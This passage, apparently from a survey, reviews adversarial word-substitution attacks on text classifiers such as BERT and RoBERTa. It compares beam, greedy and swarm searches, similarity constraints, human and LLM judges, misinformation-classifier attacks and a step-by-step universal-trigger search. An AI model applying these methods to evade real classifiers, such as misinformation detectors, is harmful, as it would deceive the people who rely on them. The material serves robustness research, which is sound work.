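Yoo and colleagues base their advice mainly on the length of the text. For one or two sentences they recommend beam search, which needs only slightly more queries than the alternatives at that length. For anything longer than a few sentences, the quadratic growth in beam search's queries starts to matter, and they consider ranking the most practical choice. They also recommend ranking when time is short, as in adversarial training. For long texts where only the success rate matters, they recommend beam search or particle swarm optimisation.

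Their figures also support plain greedy search as a compromise, although it isn't among their recommendations. Against BERT on Movie Reviews with HowNet, it came within 2.6 points of beam search with width eight, used a third of the queries and changed almost the same share of words.

The 2020 paper questions the value of PWWS. It was the best of the ranking methods, but it needed more queries than greedy search in eight of the 15 cases and had a higher success rate in only two.

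The genetic algorithm did even worse for the number of queries it used. It used more queries than beam search of width eight in 11 cases and had a higher success rate in one, by 0.4 points. Against BERT on Yelp, even greedy search beat it in all three search spaces, with between a sixth and a third of the queries. This is consistent with the weakness described earlier, that the number of mutations does not grow with the length of the text. The result is compatible with that of Morris and colleagues, who found that a population helped when they compared the genetic algorithm with a ranked greedy search. They had not tried plain greedy search, which is equally simple.

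### Are the effects of edits nearly submodular?

Because greedy search came close to beam search, Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular. They add that attacks on image classifiers have used this property to save queries, but that the attack by Lei and colleagues was the only text attack to have done so.

The counterexample that Liu and colleagues later found in BERT does not refute this weaker claim, because the gain from the edit grew only from about 0.0003 to 0.0005 percentage points. Exact submodularity rules out any increase, but approximate submodularity allows one this small.

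The evidence for the claim is indirect, however. Greedy search can also do well because a text has many adversarial versions and the search only needs to find one. A small gain from a wider beam also doesn't show that edits rarely work well together, because a beam of eight can miss pairs that do. The results also don't suggest that transformers are especially close to submodular, since widening the beam from one to eight on Yelp and Movie Reviews added 3.3 points on average against BERT but only 1.1 against the LSTM.

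On other tasks, greedy search can fail completely. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) corrupts some of the input-output examples from which a system infers a program. In tasks that no single corruption could break, exact search found pairs that did. Greedy search found none, because the first corruption could look harmless until the second was in place. Beam search with a width of 32 matched exact search throughout. That width was large, since the simplest tasks had only 15 candidates. If the harder tasks had a similar number of single corruptions, the beam would have kept them all and tried every pair.

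### Limits of the study

Many of the differences are small, and Yoo and colleagues give no margins of error. On Movie Reviews, the 0.6-point difference between beam widths four and eight amounts to three texts out of 500. The population methods make random choices, so another run could change their results by that much. No beam was wider than eight, and all the edits were word substitutions in English.

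The study relied on automatic measures of quality. With WordNet synonyms, every altered text was supposed to have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, but the average similarities reported for short film reviews, measured with the same encoder, were between 0.83 and 0.87. The check during the search must have differed from the final measurement, so some texts in this search space were less similar to the original than the constraint should have allowed.

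The victim models were also small and weak by later standards. The version of BERT tested has about 110 million parameters, and *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) argues that such benchmark tasks are too easy. Researchers now run similar tests on newer models. *PivotAttack* (2026), for example, compares attacks on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 with limits of 50 to 500 queries. These attacks use only the model's predicted label, while the 2020 searches relied on its probabilities.

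## Whether search matters, and whether the examples are valid, 2020–2023

The 2020 comparison assumed that the choice of search method matters. A year later, Berger, Riezler and colleagues disputed this in *Don't Search for a Search Method*. They had set out to build a better search, and their attack tries a few neighbours of a word in the counter-fitted word vectors, uses the victim model's outputs to estimate the direction in which the score rises, and moves to the nearest word in that direction. A similar method had done very well on images, but on short film reviews their attack did no better than greedy search. It fooled BERT on 20.4% of the reviews, compared with 20.6% for greedy search. They then tested how well an attack could do with hardly any search.

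### Random substitution against beam search

Berger and colleagues' simplest baseline visits the words in random order, replaces each with a random one of its 50 nearest neighbours, and keeps the replacement unless the score falls. A stronger version makes repeated passes through the text until the label changes or the queries run out. They compared both with the searches from 2020 in the word-vector search space, first with the 2020 study's strict minimums of 0.9 for word similarity and BERTScore, then with no constraints. An appendix gives results with both minimums lowered to 0.7.

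| Minimum similarity | Search | Success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Repeated random | 17.3% | 15 | 13.9% |
| | Ranked by deletion | 17.0% | 30 | 11.7% |
| | Greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 9.6% |
| | Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 10.1% |
| 0.7 | Repeated random | 63.9% | 18 | 27.9% |
| | Ranked by deletion | 78.8% | 68 | 20.1% |
| | Greedy | 84.6% | 209 | 14.2% |
| | Beam search, width 8 | 90.2% | 933 | 14.3% |
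| None | Repeated random | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| | Ranked by deletion | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| | Greedy | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| | Beam search, width 8 | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% |

With strict constraints, beam search gained 4.5 percentage points over random substitution and used almost twelve times as many queries. Without constraints, it gained 1.3 points and used more than 150 times as many queries. Berger and colleagues conclude that the victim models are too easy to fool and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods.

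The results at 0.7 fit the title of their paper less well. Beam search beat random substitution by 26 points, and widening the beam from one to eight added 5.6 points, more than in either of the other settings. This is to be expected, because search affects the success rate when successful texts exist but are rare. If an attacker has only a handful of permitted edits, any method soon tries most of them, and if every neighbour is allowed, successful texts are so common that a random walk finds one.

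Repeated random substitution also had an advantage over the other methods because it could change the same word more than once. The published pseudocode draws each new substitute from the neighbours of the current word, so two substitutions can produce a word that was never a neighbour of the original, unless a constraint compares the result with the original. Its success rate would probably have been lower if it had followed the same rules as the other methods.

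The last column of the table shows a clearer benefit of search. Without constraints, random substitution changed seven or eight words of a 20-word review, while beam search changed about two. Greedy search changed almost as few with less than half the queries, so widening the beam again did little to reduce the number of changed words.

### Why strict constraints leave little to search

The counter-fitted vectors cover 65,713 words. At a minimum similarity of 0.9, a word has 0.72 neighbours on average. Words with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of the words have any. The other constraints remove some of these neighbours.

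By a rough calculation, the remaining search space is small. A 20-word review with five replaceable words and three substitutes for each has 4^5 − 1 = 1,023 altered versions, compared with 6.7 × 10^20 if every word had ten substitutes. By the earlier formulas, greedy search then needs at most 45 queries and a beam of eight at most 255, which is consistent with the averages of 35 and 175 in the table. Particle swarm optimisation used 2,456 queries and succeeded on 22.0% of the reviews, hardly more than the beam. Both were probably close to the highest success rate any search could achieve in this space. An exhaustive search would have been feasible and could have confirmed this, but Berger and colleagues did not run one.

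Their diagnosis applies to the word-vector search space, but not to all three spaces in the 2020 comparison. With HowNet substitutes, which are far more numerous, greedy search beat deletion ranking by 25 points on the same kind of review.

### What human judges accept

The threshold of 0.9 comes from a survey. For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues showed workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk 100 successful examples, with the original and altered texts side by side. Ten workers rated each pair on whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers considered the meaning preserved if the average was at least 4. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic algorithm 2.70. The wording of the question matters because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most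 of their words, even if they mean different things.

LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples. Workers shown single film reviews guessed correctly whether a computer had altered them 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which also used both automatic measures and human judges, found that most attacks fooled the classifiers but often produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the original label.

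Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that people would accept. They set a minimum of 0.9 between the old and new word, based on ratings of word pairs, and 0.98 between whole texts, based on ratings of texts generated at several settings. They measured the similarity of whole texts with a version of BERT trained for that purpose. They put both thresholds and the grammar checker into TextFooler and left its search unchanged.

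| Texts | Meaning rating, original constraints | Meaning rating, strict | Success rate, original constraints | Success rate, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing it alone raised the rate on short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

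Morris and colleagues infer that models are relatively robust to the synonym attacks of the time when the attacks preserve meaning and grammar. Berger and colleagues see similarly low success rates as a sign that the constraints are too strict. A threshold rejects any text that the encoder scores too low, even a valid one, and at 0.9 most words have no substitute left. A low success rate may therefore reflect a short list of substitutes as much as a robust model. To tell the two apart, researchers would need many more substitutes that human judges rate just as highly.

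From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the strict version produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data slightly lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding the strict version's slightly raised it. Neither set made the model measurably harder to fool.

### How many of the substitutes are synonyms

Many of the bad examples come from the lists of substitutes. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 4,140 news texts that PWWS had successfully altered to fool BERT. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which groups them by sense, but it doesn't distinguish between the senses. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and its synonym is "commend". PWWS can also substitute "urge" or "advocate", which WordNet lists under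 another sense of "recommend".

Of the 26,600 words that PWWS replaced, only about 20% received a synonym for the right sense, while 75.4% received a synonym for a different sense and 3.8% a related form of the same word, such as another tense. These shares are approximate because a program decided which sense each word had in its sentence. WordNet also draws fine distinctions between senses, so a synonym for a neighbouring sense can sometimes still fit.

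The other sources contain even fewer synonyms. Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had replaced in a set of news texts, and sorted them using WordNet.

| Source of 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
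| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Nobody rated the "other words", some of which may be acceptable in context. But with lists like these, the quality of the final text depends almost entirely on the constraints, and Chiang and Lee found weaknesses in all three of the usual ones:

- A threshold on word vectors separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but hardly separates the right sense from a wrong one. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.98 on the antonyms and 0.63 on the wrong senses. It scored 0.43 on forms of the same word, which are usually closer to the original than a true synonym is.
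- The Universal Sentence Encoder gave texts with antonyms nearly the same similarity as texts with synonyms. Even after the researchers replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher, while many attacks set the minimum at about 0.85 or lower.
- LanguageTool missed most wrong verb forms. The researchers put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news texts, and the checker reported 0.97 errors per text.

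The strict version of TextFooler raises the similarity threshold, which favours forms of the same word, and its grammar checker misses many of the resulting mistakes. Chiang and Lee found that this version's examples were often ungrammatical changes of a verb's form, and they count such texts as invalid. But a reader usually understands a sentence with a wrong verb ending, so a classifier that changes its prediction because of one has made a real error, though not the kind that a synonym attack is meant to reveal.

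### What readers notice

Most papers that introduced an attack tested it on a few people, if any. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine attacks. The texts were English reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant saw original and altered texts in random order, labelled the sentiment of each and said whether a computer had altered it.

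Participants labeled 88.8% of the original texts correctly, but only 71.9% of the adversarial ones. The attacks could have caused this drop by reversing the sentiment of about 22% of the texts and leaving the others as clear as before, or by making about 44% so obscure that readers could only guess.

The next table shows six of the attacks. The genetic algorithm is a faster version of the one described earlier.

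| Attack | Substitutes | Search | Original label | Suspected as altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | BERT | Ranked greedy | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Zang and colleagues' attack | HowNet | Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | Ranked greedy | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | Ranked greedy | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | Word vectors | Genetic | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | Word vectors | Ranked greedy | 85.9% | 61.5% |
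| None (original texts) | – | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Whether a text kept its label depended more on the source of the substitutes than on the search. TextFooler and the genetic algorithm search very differently but both take substitutes from the counter-fitted vectors, and they did about equally well. Scores for the four ranked greedy attacks ran from 55% to 86%. BAE's texts raised less suspicion than most but lost their label most often, as one might expect when a model suggests substitutes that fit the sentence.

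Readers suspected 60.3% of adversarial texts. They identified 45% of the altered words in the texts they suspected, and 52% when the researchers told them how many words to look for. Readers found texts with more altered words more suspicious and less clear, but the number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether they gave the original label. Because beam search alters fewer words, it may therefore make an altered text look more natural without making it more likely to be valid.

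None of the nine attacks used beam search, so any conclusion about beam search is an inference from other methods. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose texts evenly by the share of words changed, up to 40% for most attacks and 20% for the genetic ones. An attack that usually changes few words would therefore look less suspicious in practice than in this survey.

### How a search exploits a weak similarity measure

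The score also rises when an edit reverses a text's meaning, so the search relies on the similarity test to reject such texts, and a single mistake by the test can be enough for the search to return one. If the test wrongly passes 1% of these texts, and its mistakes are independent, a search that generates 30 of them has a 26% chance of getting at least one through, and a search that generates 200 has an 87% chance. A wider beam can therefore raise the reported success rate without finding any further fault in the victim model. The effect is strongest for robust models, which have few real adversarial examples for the search to find first.

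*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) used beam search to look for such mistakes directly. The attack does not use the classifier. It replaces words with antonyms and tries to keep the similarity above a minimum, and it succeeds once it has changed a set number of words, three in the main experiment. In one example, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down", and the Universal Sentence Encoder still gave the pair a similarity of 0.93. A model that compares the new sentence with a description of two seated men now correctly outputs "contradiction", but an ordinary attack would have recorded this as the model's failure.

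Ordinary attacks succeeded more than twice as often as this one at any given threshold, so Morris infers that most published examples may be real classifier errors. The evidence for this is weak because nobody checked the ordinary successes by hand. Some may be mistakes by the similarity measure, and this attack finds only some of those mistakes because it is limited to antonyms.

On a fixed set of sentences altered with synonyms or antonyms, BERTScore distinguished the two kinds of change better than the Universal Sentence Encoder did. But when the measures were used to constrain attacks, the encoder was the better constraint for all nine classifiers. Morris suggests that BERTScore is good at judging changes of one or two words and worse at larger ones. Whatever the reason, a measure's accuracy on a fixed test set does not show how reliable it is when a search can exploit its errors. Two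 of the three search spaces in the 2020 comparison relied on BERTScore.

Human judges found that only 7% of the texts altered by Fazla and colleagues' beam search preserved the original meaning, which shows what can happen when a wide beam is used against a robust victim. For fact-checking, the search used a beam width of 10 and 30 replacements per word against BERT, but a width of 60 and 80 replacements per word against the adversarially trained RoBERTa. Nearly all the texts that the judges read came from attacks on this RoBERTa model. The search stopped after finding ten successful texts and returned the one with the highest automatic similarity score. One altered claim replaced "together" with "pants", stating that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being pants". Across all tasks, the search inserted "facts" 559 times and "advertisement" 488 times, presumably because the classifiers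 associate these words with one of the labels.

Fazla and colleagues attribute part of the incoherence to the wide beam. But their search could also delete words, and its replacements came from a language model that did not see the original word. Nobody rated texts from a narrow beam for comparison, so it is unknown how much the beam's width contributed.

### Language models as judges, 2025–2026

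Recent studies increasingly use a language model to judge whether an altered text is still valid. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this for five attacks that have access only to the victim model's label. These attacks begin with a heavily altered text that already fools the model and use their remaining queries to bring it closer to the original, so more search directly improves quality. HQA-Attack, an existing attack, changed 25.2% of the words with 50 queries per short film review and 14.4% with 150 queries.

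GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labelled 91.5% of the unaltered short reviews correctly, but after the attacks it gave the original label to only 60.6% to 66.2%. Ten human volunteers, who labelled 50 texts per attack from a run with more queries, gave the original label to 62.8% to 70.4%, which suggests that the attacks had not simply fooled GPT-4o too. On Yelp reviews, which are longer, GPT-4o gave the original label to at least 92% for every attack, probably because a long review contains much other evidence of the writer's opinion.

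These figures also support the finding that fewer edits do not guarantee validity. With 50 queries, LBA, the new attack by Guo and colleagues, changed 14.0% of the words in short reviews, while an older attack, TextHoaxer, changed 21.6%. GPT-4o gave the original label to almost the same share of texts from each, 66.2% for LBA and 66.1% for TextHoaxer. The volunteers did see a difference in the run with more queries, giving the original label to 70.4% of LBA's texts and 66.0% of TextHoaxer's.

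A judge can also decide which attacks count as successful. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) altered questions so that a language model would give answers unfaithful to a document it had been shown. Token-by-token searches generate thousands of candidates, too many for a language model to check, so they used a similarity threshold, which takes little compute, during the search. Afterwards, an attack counted as a success only if a language model found that the old and new questions each implied the other.

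Under this rule, a coordinate search guided by gradients succeeded on 0% to 27% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. A method that has a language model rewrite the whole question succeeded on 15% to 61%. The strict check could explain this gap, but so could the coordinate search's much narrower choice of edits. On 150 examples, the judge's agreement with two human annotators was 0.68 and 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

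The rewriting method comes from *SECA* (2025), which runs the judge during the search. To save money, it uses GPT-4.1-Mini to check a rewritten question only if that question beats the best one so far. This makes a strict check affordable, but the search keeps submitting its most effective candidates until the judge accepts one, so even a judge with a low error rate can eventually accept an invalid question in a long search.

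The unusual wording that attacks produce may make a judge less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language models that judge whether an attack on another model has produced harmful output, which is a different task from judging whether meaning is preserved. The judges' accuracy, measured against 6,442 human-verified labels, fell to nearly chance under conditions typical of such attacks, and they substantially overstated the attacks' success rate.

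## Modified beam searches for text, code and DNA, 2021–2025

Researchers kept modifying beam search after 2020, despite doubts about search. Several versions combine it with word importance ranking. Each round considers substitutes only for the next word in the ranking, so it takes at most b·T queries, where b is the beam width and T is the number of substitutes per word.

The fixed order can force the search to make harmful substitutions. The plain algorithm can change any word in each round, so it can leave a word alone if all its substitutes are bad. A ranked beam search that keeps only texts from the latest round has to change every word it reaches, even if every substitute lowers the score.

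### Carrying texts over to the next round

Two attacks solve this by also keeping texts from the previous round. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) pools the old and new texts and keeps the b best. An earlier attack by Zhao and colleagues (2021) keeps the b best new texts and all the old ones.

The earlier three-word example shows the difference. The edits are A, B and C, the limit is two edits, and only BC scores above 0.5. Suppose a search of width two tries the edits in the order A, B, C. After the first round, the plain rule keeps only A, while both carry-over rules keep A and the unaltered text. The second round tries B.

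| Rule | New texts in round two | Kept after round two | Run in round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | AB (0.35) | AB | None, since ABC has three edits |
| Zhu and colleagues | AB (0.35), B (0.25) | AB, A | AC (0.38) |
| Zhao and colleagues | AB (0.35), B (0.25) | AB, B, A, unaltered text | BC (0.60), AC (0.38), C (0.20) |

The 2021 rule succeeds with a beam width of two, while the 2023 rule would need a width of three to keep B. Neither rule can recover a text it has dropped, because the search processes each word only once.

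Zhu and colleagues' rule doesn't add to the worst-case number of queries, since the search has already scored the old texts and still keeps only b texts. With width one, it rejects any replacement that lowers the score, which the ranked searches in the 2020 comparison did not do. Under Zhao and colleagues' 2021 rule, the set grows by b texts in every round, so the search loses the worst-case saving from changing words in a fixed order. It can need as many queries as the plain algorithm, which can change any word in any round. For 20 words, ten substitutes each and a width of three, the worst case is 5,900 queries, compared with 580 for a ranked beam search that keeps three texts.

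### The improved beam search of 2021

Zhao and colleagues found that, in attacks on BERT, their rule with width one succeeded more often than the plain rule with width six on both short film reviews and Yelp reviews. But the two rules define width differently. At these widths, both searches have expanded up to 55 texts after ten words, and from then on their search expands more per round.

A limit on changes may also have put the plain search at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words, which allows four changes in a 17-word review. Every text in the plain search's fifth round has five changes, so if the limit applied here, that search could use only the first four words on its list. The comparison shows that carrying texts over improves a search that changes words in a fixed order, but not that it beats a beam search free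 to change any word.

The comparison with other attacks is fairer because all of them used the same synonyms from WordNet and HowNet. The table gives each attack's success rate and number of queries against BERT. The improved beam search used a beam width of three.

| Texts | PWWS | Particle swarm | Improved beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 79.9%, 307 | 90.9%, 392 | 91.6%, 403 |
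| SNLI sentence pairs | 45.1%, 203 | 78.4%, 329 | 79.7%, 389 |
| Long film reviews | 94.7%, 3,009 | 99.8%, 5,246 | 100%, 1,313 |
| Yelp reviews | 92.5%, 2,006 | 94.9%, 4,295 | 94.4%, 1,634 |

On short texts, the improved beam search gained about one percentage point over the particle swarm, but used slightly more queries and changed more of the words. On long texts it used 62% to 75% fewer queries, but the carry-over rule probably contributed little to this saving, because Zhao and colleagues begin with a different search on long texts. This search uses an ordinary beam and does not rank the words. Its first round tries only the closest synonym of every word, its second round tries the second closest, and so on. They run the carry-over search only if this fails. Trying one synonym per word at a time avoids the large first round that makes plain greedy search use many queries on long texts.

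### Yelp reviews and mouse genes

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) applies the same search to text and DNA. Its DNA classifiers decide whether a sequence of up to 400 letters is a real mouse exon, a coding stretch of a gene, or an exon with half its letters changed at random. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three letters called codons, and several codons can stand for the same building block of a protein. The attack swaps only codons with the same meaning, so the altered gene still produces the same protein. This is a much firmer constraint than a similarity score for sentences. It is less clear that the label stays correct, since a real exon with swapped codons may no longer occur in any mouse.

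By changing 9% to 10% of the letters, the attack cut an LSTM's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9% and a convolutional network's from 90.8% to 8.0%. Kuleshov and colleagues then compared, under the same constraints, what they call full beam search with a greedy search that handles the symbols in order of importance.

| LSTM's accuracy under attack | Prioritised greedy search | "Full beam search" |
|---|---|---|
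| Gene classification | 12.3% | 8.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 10.9% | 5.9% |

The full search gained 3.4 points on genes and 5.0 on reviews, which doesn't suggest that width matters more outside language. The comparison provides little evidence about width in either domain, because the appendix gives a beam width of one for both. That width "proved sufficient" for DNA, and on text a wider beam took longer without noticeably improving the examples. The "full beam search" was therefore probably plain greedy search, and its advantage came from choosing among all positions in every round. Greedy search had a similar lead over deletion ranking in the 2020 comparison, averaging 5.3 points.

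The Yelp figures also need some caution. Elsewhere in the paper, an LSTM keeps 33.2% accuracy on Yelp under the main attack, compared with 5.9% here, so the two tests must have used different settings.

Kuleshov and colleagues don't report query counts, so these are rough estimates. An exon of 400 letters has 133 codons. If each codon has two alternatives and the attack needs 38 swaps, greedy search takes about 8,700 queries, a ranked search at most 400, and a beam of width eight nearly 70,000.

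The paper also offers a reason why harmful substitutes are so common in text. Suppose V words tell nothing about the label, each making up a share p of a training set of D words. Some will still appear more often in one class by chance. The expected number whose log-ratio of frequencies between the classes exceeds γ is at least

V · ( 1 − Φ(γ/σ) ), with σ² = (1/p − 1)/D,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a million words of training data and 50,000 such words, each making up one word in 100,000, at least 700 will look twice as common in a given class as in the other. A linear classifier turns these accidents into weights and adds them up, and greedy search is enough when effects add up. This can hardly explain the DNA results, because there are only 64 codons and 100,000 training sequences, which leaves little room for chance. Those classifiers more likely learned which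 of several equivalent codons real genes favour.

### A wider beam or better substitutes

Zhu and colleagues changed the substitutes as well as the search. For each word, their attack takes 50 candidates from word vectors and 50 from BERT, then filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity. They tested the two changes separately against BERT on short film reviews. Both tests start from a success rate of 89.0% with 101 queries, so the test of width apparently used word vectors alone, and the test of substitutes a width of one. Together with the main result, they give four combinations:

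| Substitutes | Width | Success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 1 | 89.0% | 101 | 15.5% |
| Word vectors | 10 | 92.6% | 516 | 15.1% |
| Word vectors and BERT | 1 | 95.3% | 140 | 11.7% |
| Word vectors and BERT | 10 | 97.9% | 650 | 9.7% |

Most of the improvement came from adding BERT's suggested substitutes, which added 6.3 points with 39 more queries and cut the share of changed words by about a quarter. Widening the beam instead added 3.6 points and took 415 more queries. With BERT's substitutes in place, widening the beam added another 2.6 points and took 510 more queries.

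In Zhu and colleagues' comparison with older attacks, each attack used its own source of substitutes, so the search spaces differed. Particle swarm optimisation succeeded on 92.5% of the same kind of review with 5,125 queries, but it could use only substitutes from HowNet. BeamAttack required a sentence similarity of at least 0.5, while the 2020 comparison required at least 0.9. In one example, BeamAttack made a favourable review look negative by changing "empathy" to "pity". This is a small edit, but "pity" is arguably not a synonym.

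*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) changes the score that guides the beam, ranking candidates by differences in the model's probabilities. It reports success rates 8.6% to 19.5% higher than earlier attacks. The attack also uses a pre-trained language model, so the new score may not account for the whole gain.

### BeamAttack for misinformation classifiers

A second attack called BeamAttack took second place in a 2024 competition on fooling misinformation classifiers. *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024* (Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter, 2024) describes the original version, and Fazla and colleagues extended the analysis in 2025. The attack goes through the words in order of importance and can replace, remove or keep each one. Keeping a word has the same effect as the carry-over rule. The attack collects several successful texts, usually ten, and returns the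 one closest to the original by BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity.

The competition's score is the product of three numbers: attack success (1 or 0), the BLEURT similarity of the two texts, and their character-level similarity, both between 0 and 1. A successful attack with similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.72. The table gives the average score for each victim model, with queries per text in brackets.

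| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 0.90 (937) | 0.84 (4,328) | 0.67 (4,597) |
| Propaganda | 0.70 (593) | 0.69 (1,373) | 0.45 (10,287) |
| Fact-checking | 0.76 (1,549) | 0.79 (1,391) | 0.82 (499) |
| Rumours | 0.83 (3,832) | 0.59 (10,619) | 0.54 (15,458) |
| Covid-19 | 0.72 (837) | 0.71 (2,629) | 0.66 (6,491) |

Attacking RoBERTa, the adversarially trained model, usually took more queries and gave lower scores. Fact-checking was the exception, but it was also the task where human judges found that few altered texts kept their meaning.

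The older BERT-Attack scored between 0.18 and 0.60 against BERT, with 80 to 774 queries. The new attack did better on every task, but it also used different substitutes, could delete words, and had a beam width tuned for each task and model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search. OpenFact, the winning entry, combined several attack methods. It scored 0.83 on biased news and 0.62 on propaganda against RoBERTa, mainly because its texts stayed closer to the originals.

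Tests on 30 propaganda texts come closer to isolating the effect of beam width. Raising both the width and the number of replacements per word from 10 to 100 increased the score against RoBERTa from 0.44 to 0.55, and queries from 531 to 16,500. The attack already succeeded on all 30 texts with both set to 20, so the later gains came from finding adversarial texts more similar to the originals. With a width of 40, increasing the replacements per word from 40 to 70 raised the score from 0.513 to 0.525. Widening the beam to 70 as well raised it only to 0.53 and used about 3,500 more queries per text. With so few texts, this last difference could easily be chance.

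By Fazla and colleagues' counts, roughly 2,350 of 6,503 successful texts differed from the original by a single replaced word. Trying every one-word replacement would have found these without a beam.

The researchers also tried ranking with LIME, which takes more computation because it runs the victim model on hundreds of variations of a text and fits a simple linear model to the results. For fact-checking against BERT, this raised the score from 0.78 to 0.80 and the number of queries from 733 to 5,520. For rumours, it lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.54.

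### Filtering candidates early

Filtering out half the substitutes saves roughly enough computation to double the beam width. In *TABS*, Choi, Kim and Lee (2022) combine filtering with a wider beam, keeping several candidates and using the context to filter them by meaning. They criticise earlier attacks for relying on greedy search, and say it was hard to shrink the search space without losing performance.

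TABS attacks models trained on both natural language and program code. Choi and colleagues tested it on code search, in which a model judges whether a piece of code matches a description or finds the code that does. They call TABS a textual attack, which suggests that it edits the description, not the code. If so, their tests provide little evidence about how well beam search works on code itself. TABS also changes both the search and the filter, so any advantage over greedy attacks might not come from the beam.

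Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* that TABS, the 2023 BeamAttack and the 2021 search all suffer from "early-commitment bias" because they filter by meaning with fixed or precomputed rules. Such an attack discards candidates that look unpromising at first, and if one is needed at a later stage, it has to do the extra work of generating candidates again.

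For example, a grammar check that runs on single edits to "the film is moving" rejects both "films" for "film" and "are" for "is", although the two changes together make a correct sentence. The search therefore never reaches "the films are moving". A wider beam cannot help, because the check has removed both words from the search space. Carrying texts over does not help either, because it only preserves texts that the search has already kept.

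A precomputed filter can also be too lenient. The 2023 BeamAttack's pseudocode tests each substitute alone in the original text but does not test the combined text, so small shifts in meaning can add up, as in TextFooler's pseudocode. Checking every new text would catch this, but it would require running the similarity model about as often as the victim model.

Zhang and colleagues instead measure similarity at the end of each clause and use the result to choose bolder or more cautious substitutes. Their experiments compare this rule with other complete attacks and with a rule that always picks the middle candidate on the list. Neither comparison measures how many successful attacks a beam search misses by filtering early.

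## From universal triggers to coordinate search, 2019–2023

The searches described so far edit a given text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead looked for a universal adversarial trigger, a short sequence that works when added to any text of a certain kind, such as any favourable film review. The search requires the model's weights but runs only once, and anyone can then add the trigger to new texts without access to the model.

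A universal trigger leaves the original text unchanged, so the attacker needs no list of synonyms and can use any token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.3 × 10^13 triggers of length three. The length is fixed in advance, so the search doesn't have to count edits and can replace the token at the same position as often as necessary. But each candidate has to work on many texts, so scoring it means running the model on a batch of texts and averaging the loss.

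### A beam across positions

Wallace and colleagues combine HotFlip's gradient estimate with a beam search that moves through the trigger from left to right:

1. Start with a filler word such as "the", repeated to the chosen length.
2. Add the current trigger to a batch of texts, run the model forward and backward, and average the gradient over the batch.
3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most. This takes less computation than a forward pass.
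4. At the leftmost position, try the k shortlisted tokens, measure the true loss on the batch, and keep the b best sequences. At each later position, try its k tokens in every kept sequence and again keep the b best.
5. Make the best sequence the current trigger and go back to step 2 with a new batch.

The beam lasts for only one sweep through the trigger, because each sweep starts from a single sequence. All the shortlists in a sweep come from the same gradient, so the shortlist for the last position doesn't reflect the tokens just placed at earlier positions, although the measured losses do.

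For a trigger of n tokens, a shortlist of k tokens and a beam of width b, a sweep checks k + (n − 1)·b·k candidates. With n = 8 and k = 20, this is 160 checks for a width of one and 720 for a width of five.

### Accuracy before and after

The table shows how the triggers affected two kinds of classifier. For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express sentiment. For SNLI, they added a single word to the second sentence of each pair, and the figures are averages over the five best words for each label.

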